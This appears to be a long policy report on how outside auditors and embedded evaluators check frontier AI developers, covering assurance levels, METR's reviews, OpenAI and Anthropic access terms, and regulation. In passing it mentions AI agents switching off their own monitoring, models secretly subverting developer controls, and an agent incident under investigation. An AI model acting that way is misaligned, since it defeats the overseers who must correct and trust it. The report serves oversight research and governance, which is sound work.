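If deep audits wrongly failed one true claim in ten, confidence in a claim that passed would still be about 95%. But 7 of the 34 claims that failed would be true, so a failed audit would no longer prove that a claim was false. Deep access also matters less when most of a company's claims are true. If 95 of its 100 claims are true, passing a shallow audit raises confidence in a claim to about 96%, and passing a deep audit raises it to more than 99%.

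These percentages are invented, and a real auditor's catch rate would vary from claim to claim. For example, someone with a web browser can catch nearly every missing model card but almost no missing internal safeguards. A dishonest company would also know what its auditor could see, and would make its false claims about things the auditor couldn't.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how deep it went. The table gives their rough estimates of cost and feasibility from January 2026.

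| | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months. Black-box tests of one system, a few non-public documents and some interviews. | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment. | $300,000–$600,000. Feasible already. |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least. Grey-box access, internal safety documents, records of computing use, and interviews across several teams. | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud. | $1 million or more. Early to mid-2026, with investment. |
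| **AAL-3, high** | Several years. White-box access, and authority to examine any system or decision. | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties. | Several million dollars a year. Possibly early 2027, with significant investment. |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous. Several independent teams, inspections at short notice and checks of the hardware. | Entirely new methods of evasion. | Several million dollars a year. Possibly late 2027, with significant investment. |

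Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, while an auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use.

An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a test often exposes subtle problems, such as errors in how the developer ran it or a model's surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. But the auditor may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact questions and scoring rules, which are hard to obtain. Models also vary in how they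 answer the same question, so a different score doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake.

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out significant deception, and they judged it infeasible in January 2026. They compare AAL-4 to the checks countries need before they will trust one another to keep an arms-control treaty.

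An auditor can't ask for documents about a model without knowing that it exists. One remedy is compute accounting, in which the auditor tracks how a company uses its computing power. For example, a developer with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 6.6 million of them, the missing 600,000 might be idle time and repairs, or an undisclosed training run. The company could also hide a training run by recording it as customer use, and then no chip-hours would be missing.

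Ordinary records are therefore not enough. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and hardware that can produce proof of what it has been running. They also propose taking some chips apart to look for tampering, and paying whistleblowers who reveal unrecorded computing. The auditor in the example would also have to find any chips the developer rented elsewhere. Much of this technology still needs development, so for now an auditor can detect carelessness far more reliably than deliberate deception.

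### What a compliance review covers

A compliance review is narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose, because it covers only whether a developer follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out six questions that anyone designing such a review has to answer, and suggests a minimalist and a more ambitious answer to each.

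| | Minimalist | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| **Who carries it out?** | One of the Big Four accounting firms. | A Big Four firm together with a firm that evaluates AI models. |
| **What can the reviewer see?** | High-level material, such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements. | Internal procedures and reports as well, plus staff interviews. |
| **How does the reviewer judge compliance?** | Against the framework's own wording. | Against a short list of specific checks based on the framework. |
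| **What do outsiders learn?** | That a review took place. | The overall result. Governments, industry bodies and business customers also get a private summary. |
| **What happens after a breach?** | The company delays nothing. | The company delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas. |
| **When does it happen?** | Whenever the company chooses. | Every 12 months. |

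Their "comprehensive" version adds a longer list of checks, a public summary, and evidence from daily work and technical systems. They think leading developers could manage either version in the table for a first review.

Accountants have long experience checking compliance but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but have little experience checking compliance, so it makes sense for the ambitious version to pair the two.

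Specific checks make vague commitments easier to verify. Suppose a developer promises to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. Homewood and colleagues would turn this into yes-or-no checks, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether staff meet to discuss it after each release. The reviewer would then test a random selection of these checks. However, the company or a firm it hires writes the checks, and a company could pass the first one by naming two people who never read the safety case.

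The minimalist version is weak enough to be misleading. A reviewer with an organisation chart can confirm that somebody has the job of safety officer, but not that anyone listens to them. A company that failed the review could also truthfully announce that it had been reviewed by outsiders and keep the result private, so such an announcement should be given very little weight. Homewood and colleagues suggest the minimalist version for companies that put cost and secrecy first, and a cautious developer might reasonably start there.

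### Following a procedure and being safe

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risks. Suppose a framework requires a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If staff run the test, the model scores below the threshold and a manager approves the release, a compliance reviewer should pass the developer. But if the test covered only textbook microbiology, the score would be weak evidence of whether the model could guide someone through the laboratory work. A developer might also fail a compliance review for skipping a required meeting, even though the model it released is safe.

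METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and examined the strength of the evidence in it. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

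METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this survey. The lowest answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. The survey's wording could also have encouraged low answers. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and nobody had credibly reported such automation in months of public use.

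The review also shows that private documents and answers can reveal mistakes that a reader of the public report could not find. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this miscount as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

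Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. But it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. METR worried that such conversations could pressure people to give reassuring answers, though it had no reason to think this had happened here. Interviews with them would have been a better check.

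METR was open about what it had not judged:

- It did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.
- It lacked the expertise to investigate in depth whether progress in automating AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields.
- It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave some evidence out of the public report.

In other reviews, METR did see what Anthropic had removed. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without redactions, and further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) later reviewed the unredacted text of a similar report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage human work, and says the public version omitted five passages. Anthropic says it redacts text that would directly help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets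 without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. Readers can't judge whether the five passages met these criteria, but they at least know that an outside reviewer has read them.

### One exercise at four companies

These reviews dealt with a case that Anthropic had written. In early 2026, METR piloted a different process by making its own assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the arrangements.

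Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its secrets METR could publish. METR then wrote a joint public report, which the companies could comment on but had no right to approve. By contrast, METR had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication of its review of the research-automation section, but Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it.

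The exercise went beyond AAL-1 in one important respect. METR assessed companies rather than a single product, so it could consider risks from models that the public had never used. But the companies supplied much of the information about themselves, and METR did not have the years of access, or the authority to examine anything, that AAL-3 would require.

METR warns that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stated that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on that.

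METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A customer choosing between two developers would therefore learn less from the report than METR learned from the exercise. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

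### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

An auditor with deeper access can steal or lose more information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They report that in one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One.

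A company can limit this danger without refusing access altogether. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts and matched six types of access with seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to logins that still work after the evaluation has ended. They recommend giving evaluators only the access a task requires, for a limited time. Homewood and colleagues add that companies can record which files a reviewer opens and keep the most sensitive documents in a guarded reading room. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything, although someone still has to combine the auditors' findings.

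A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. A double-blind evaluation keeps the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one in which evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with private questions inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The enclave's encryption protects one user from a cloud provider, but two parties with secrets to keep from each other also need to agree on which program runs inside and what results may come out. The test is encouraging, but Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so the result doesn't prove that the method would work for a long examination of a developer's largest model.

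Audits also take employees' time. METR's review of a single section of Anthropic's report lasted more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to deal with the reviewer and doing an internal review first to fix obvious problems. They warn that the fixed costs could be too high for small AI companies.

An auditor learns from interviews only what employees are willing to say. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement, or because they would lose money if a release were late. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These would give an AI company's staff some of the security that union members had on the San Onofre safety committee.

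### False assurance

An auditor who wants to keep a client may be too generous, as auditors in Gujarat often were. A clean report can also do harm if people rely on it for more than the auditor checked. Stating the assurance level and the systems examined would help prevent this. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse or lose its standing when the model, its safeguards or something else important changes. Otherwise a developer could pass an audit in March, give the model access to new tools in April and still advertise the certificate in December.

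The auditor should also report what the company refused to show. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which an auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withheld access without good reason. Under this rule, a developer that withheld its internal logs could not receive the same clean report as one that shared them.

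## Who sets the terms of access, and how does that affect the findings?

An outside evaluator gets access to an AI developer through a contract, without the statutory right of entry that a bank examiner has. The developer can refuse terms it dislikes, so it has a large say in which models the evaluator sees, whom they can question and what the public reads.

Several of the contracts signed in 2026 were for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, have access to its internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need this access to judge how a company uses AI internally. The danger from an AI agent that writes a company's code depends on what the agent can access and who reads the alerts when it misbehaves, and an evaluator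 who can only send questions to a copy of the model can't learn either of these things.

When evaluators get access also affects what they can find. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

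Working on site can also be more secure. An evaluator using a company-owned computer in a locked room doesn't need a password that a thief could use over the internet. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. It did a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in internal monitoring at both companies, including one that METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to notice.

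### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they start.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **What do evaluators examine?** | Monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can do, and alignment (whether models behave as intended) | All three, as a minimum |
| **How do they gather information?** | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
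| **How long does it last?** | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| **When does it happen?** | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| **What terms govern it?** | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
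| **What do outsiders learn?** | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| **Who hears about serious problems?** | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body if the company fails to act |

They recommend that developers give evaluators any additional information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers tell evaluators that reason. This puts the burden of justification on the developer. Suppose an evaluator asks for the records of a training run stopped early. If the contract lists what the evaluator can see and omits those records, the developer does not have to reply. Under the recommended rule, it would have to hand them over or explain why not.

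The evaluator would keep editorial control of the published report. The developer would see it before publication and could remove agreed kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluator would tell readers whether the removed passages mattered to its conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would undermine the other publication terms, because the developer would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad.

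Delays can have a similar effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for outside assessors, released in September 2026, include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, as long as the contract limits how long the developer can take.

Escalation matters because even a quarterly report can be too slow. If an evaluator finds on 2 January that agents can switch off their own monitoring, the report's readers might not find out until the end of March. An evaluator with the right to approach the board could tell directors the same week. But directors may share the managers' wish to keep working, which is why Charnock and colleagues want a government body to hear about the worst cases eventually.

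### What developers agreed to in 2026

According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The company first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

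The investigation's report is good evidence about what OpenAI's agents did, to the extent that the records were complete. It is weaker evidence about why they did it or whether they would do it again, because the investigators could not put the same model back in a similar situation and observe it.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes different terms for METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Continuous access would have let them do so.

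Anthropic gave METR broader access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. In return, the team does not share its work with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

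OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce develops tools for examining how they behave.

| | Scope | People, time and funding | Access, including to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR and Redwood at OpenAI: Hugging Face incident** | What the agents did | Three people, six days in July and August | Transcripts and answers to questions, but no use of the model involved | Detailed public report |
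| **METR and Redwood at OpenAI: monitoring** | Internal monitoring of agents | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, from October. METR takes no money from AI companies. | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto. Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
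| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One review, with more possible later | Narrow, in the lowest of three tiers | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Tests of models and their safeguards | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work. | Employee-like access promised, but more limited than METR's so far | More limited than METR's so far |
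| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people, four months | Agreed models and periods, and employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably another test of monitoring | METR takes no money from AI companies. | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | Public, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
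| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved | Public, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | What happens inside models during training | Researchers placed at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

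METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on the automation of AI research (5 November). OpenAI's new assessors will take longer. Even if Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

The reviewers are few compared with the size of the companies they examine. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied that big banks get teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in the matter, but his point is fair. Even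 with access to everything, six people won't be able to read most of it, so they need to be free to choose what to read.

### Does OpenAI's programme amount to employee-like access?

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The November terms are narrower in several ways.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would cover less than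 METR had proposed in October.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk meaningfully to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer therefore can't use this programme to warn Apollo confidentially about a neglected alarm.

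OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

The lack of settled standards is a weak explanation for the narrow terms, because Anthropic had agreed to much broader ones with METR a month earlier without waiting for an industry standard. OpenAI's better defence is that it has opened several parts of its work to organisations with different skills, and that a company can reasonably learn from a few limited pilots before it gives outsiders broader access. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes roughly this view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes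 the choice of partners and the work they will do, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its obligations under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees don't see everything. Charnock and colleagues make it more precise by comparing evaluators with employees who assess similar risks or with senior alignment researchers. METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to this, but it excludes details of model architecture, which could sometimes matter to a risk assessment. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The November terms at OpenAI fall well short because they require approval for each employee an evaluator wants to question, which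 a researcher on the company's own safety team would hardly need.

### When an employee says something the company won't confirm

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish the finding without OpenAI's agreement. If OpenAI has withheld the logs for security reasons, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI won't, readers will learn that the company declined to confirm something but may never learn about the missing week.

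Attestation gives a company a say over testimony about its own failures. The case for the rule is reasonable, because an engineer may misremember, or may know about one monitor but not its replacement, and the company should have a chance to correct such errors before publication. But a right to comment would provide that chance without giving the company a say over the testimony.

Apollo negotiated the right to explain such limits, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls that right an essential part of the pilot. It makes the attestation rule much less harmful, because OpenAI can't refuse in secret. It doesn't help with employees who never talk to Apollo.

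### Who pays the evaluators, and what else do they sell?

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a large consulting company, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025.

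On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the letter said, a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on the findings.

Accenture probably fails the condition on other business. The letter doesn't forbid a fixed fee, so Anthropic's direct funding is compatible with it. But an evaluator on a fixed fee can still fear losing the client, and that fear gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to report false readings. Anthropic also says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is hard to reconcile with paying one directly.

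Accenture may depend less on Anthropic than a small auditor would, because it has a lot of other business and its reputation might suffer badly if it missed a serious danger. But size alone isn't much reassurance, since Arthur Andersen was also large and had a reputation to protect before the accounting scandals that led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties could make METR more sympathetic to Anthropic, but they are a weaker incentive than a fee that the company can stop paying. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's survey of its employees.

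Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is better treated as technical help than as an independent check.

All these evaluators also depend on developers inviting them. A developer that wanted an easy review could stop inviting METR and choose a more lenient evaluator, without paying anyone to lie.

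### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers say OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety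 researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's warning to colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They gave no further details and said that they generally keep individual employment matters private.

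Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have found a serious leak that it can't describe without revealing more, or it may have punished people for doing what their jobs required. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It has not done so, although METR's new assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

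The dismissed researchers say OpenAI's complaint was about contact with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal something similar, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals may affect later assessments. An employee who reads about them and then gets a question from METR has a good reason to say as little as possible. If only a tenth of the staff who know about a problem are now willing to mention it, an evaluator might need to interview ten of them to hear about it once.

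Clear written rules would reduce this risk. If employees know in advance which subjects they can discuss, careful employees can speak freely and the company can still punish real leaks. OpenAI's approved list makes clear whom an assessor can talk to, but it excludes most people. METR's 14 October proposal to let evaluators interview staff in private seems better, and a company could combine it with written limits on a few topics, such as model architecture.

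### What can an auditor conclude after a refusal?

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 requests for evidence, ten of which would each reveal a problem. The developer grants 80, which reveal two problems, and refuses the 20 that would have revealed the other eight. If the report omits the refusals, a reader will see two problems in 80 checks and may infer that about 2.5% of the company's practices are faulty, when the true figure is 10%.

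If the report lists the refusals, readers can work out that the total is between two and 22 problems. The two problems the evaluator found are real either way. A refusal weakens evidence of safety much more than evidence of faults, so an auditor with restricted access can still report faults with confidence but should be reluctant to declare a company safe.

Publishing refusals also changes the developer's incentives. A company with harmless records has a reason to show them if readers will otherwise suspect the worst. If refusals aren't published, a company can refuse without arousing readers' suspicion, whether or not it has something to hide. A refusal is imperfect evidence of guilt because developers have legitimate secrets. In the example, 12 of the 20 refusals concealed nothing bad. It helps if developers give reasons, since readers can judge "this would reveal how we design our models"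 more easily than an unexplained refusal.

Redacting evidence from a published report affects the findings less than refusing to show it to the evaluator, because an evaluator who has seen the evidence can still take it into account. METR (2026) also judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report against four criteria, so a reader who trusts METR loses little. When a company refuses access, nobody outside it knows what the evidence shows, so even an honest evaluator can't account for it.

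An auditor denied some of the records can often give a narrower opinion instead of none. One claim Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. If OpenAI withheld the records for one month, Apollo could still report on the other months and state which month it had not seen. If OpenAI withheld most of the records, Apollo should say it could not assess the claim.

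Charnock and colleagues point out that all voluntary assessments expose developers who take part to embarrassment and legal risk while shielding those who don't. A published list of 20 refusals could make a fairly open company look worse than a rival that never invited anyone. Readers can correct for this by remembering that a developer with no outside evaluators has in effect refused every request.

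## Which governments can now verify and punish?

A developer can refuse a request from an evaluator it has invited, but a law can give public officials, or auditors they license, a right to see the evidence. By late 2026 the European Union had such a law in force for frontier AI. American states could punish some broken promises, but they had to rely mostly on developers' own reports, or on subpoenas after something had gone wrong.

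In the table, SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill.

| | Must developers follow their own frameworks? | Who may inspect? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Indirectly. Developers must control severe risks, and can show that they do so by following a code of practice that includes a framework. | The European Commission can demand documents and access to models. | Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. No known fine. |
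| **California SB 53** | Yes. | Nobody. Developers send reports to the state. | No known penalty under this law. |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No new duty. | Private verifiers, if a developer invites them. | Too new. The governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Developers must publish a framework and have an auditor check that they comply with the law's requirements. | An auditor whom the developer hires. | No. The annual audits start in 2028. |
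| **New York RAISE Act** | Yes. | A new state office will receive reports. | No. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** | Developers would have to write plans for managing severe risks. | Independent verification organisations. | No. It is still a bill. |
| **Consumer-protection law** | Only where breaking a promise misleads or unfairly harms people. | Officials can demand documents during an investigation. | Yes, in a federal investigation and a Californian lawsuit. |

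### Europe can demand access

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

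The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer up to the same amount for refusing access or supplying misleading information. None of the contracts that developers signed with evaluators in 2026 included a penalty for refusing access.

The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a developer to show that it obeys the Act. Signatories write and apply a safety framework, and they must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Suppose a signatory's framework requires a test of whether models can help with cyberattacks, and the company releases a model without running it. The Commission can ask how else the company assessed that risk, and fine it if it has no good answer. This is close to Braithwaite's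 enforced self-regulation, although the Commission doesn't have to approve a framework before a developer uses it.

The powers centre on documents and models, so officials could still miss everyday lapses that an embedded evaluator might notice.

### California can punish but not inspect

California's SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding more directly. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires them to write, publish and "comply with" a framework. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

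The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum for most of these, so a company could meet the requirement on outside assessors by describing a policy of rarely using them.

SB 53 addresses silent revisions by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The company can still weaken its promise.

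No official gains the right to enter a developer's offices. Developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, and they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The definition of an incident is narrow. Two of the four kinds involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. AI agents could therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt and the agents hadn't deceived the developer in this way.

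The law relies partly on employees in place of inspectors. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If a dismissed employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law does not list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so an engineer who tells only METR about a disabled monitor does not have this protection.

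### Audits required or encouraged by law

Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues note, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. The audits should catch missing documents and skipped procedures. But because developers hire their own auditors, Illinois may get lenient reports, as Gujarat did from auditors who feared losing clients.

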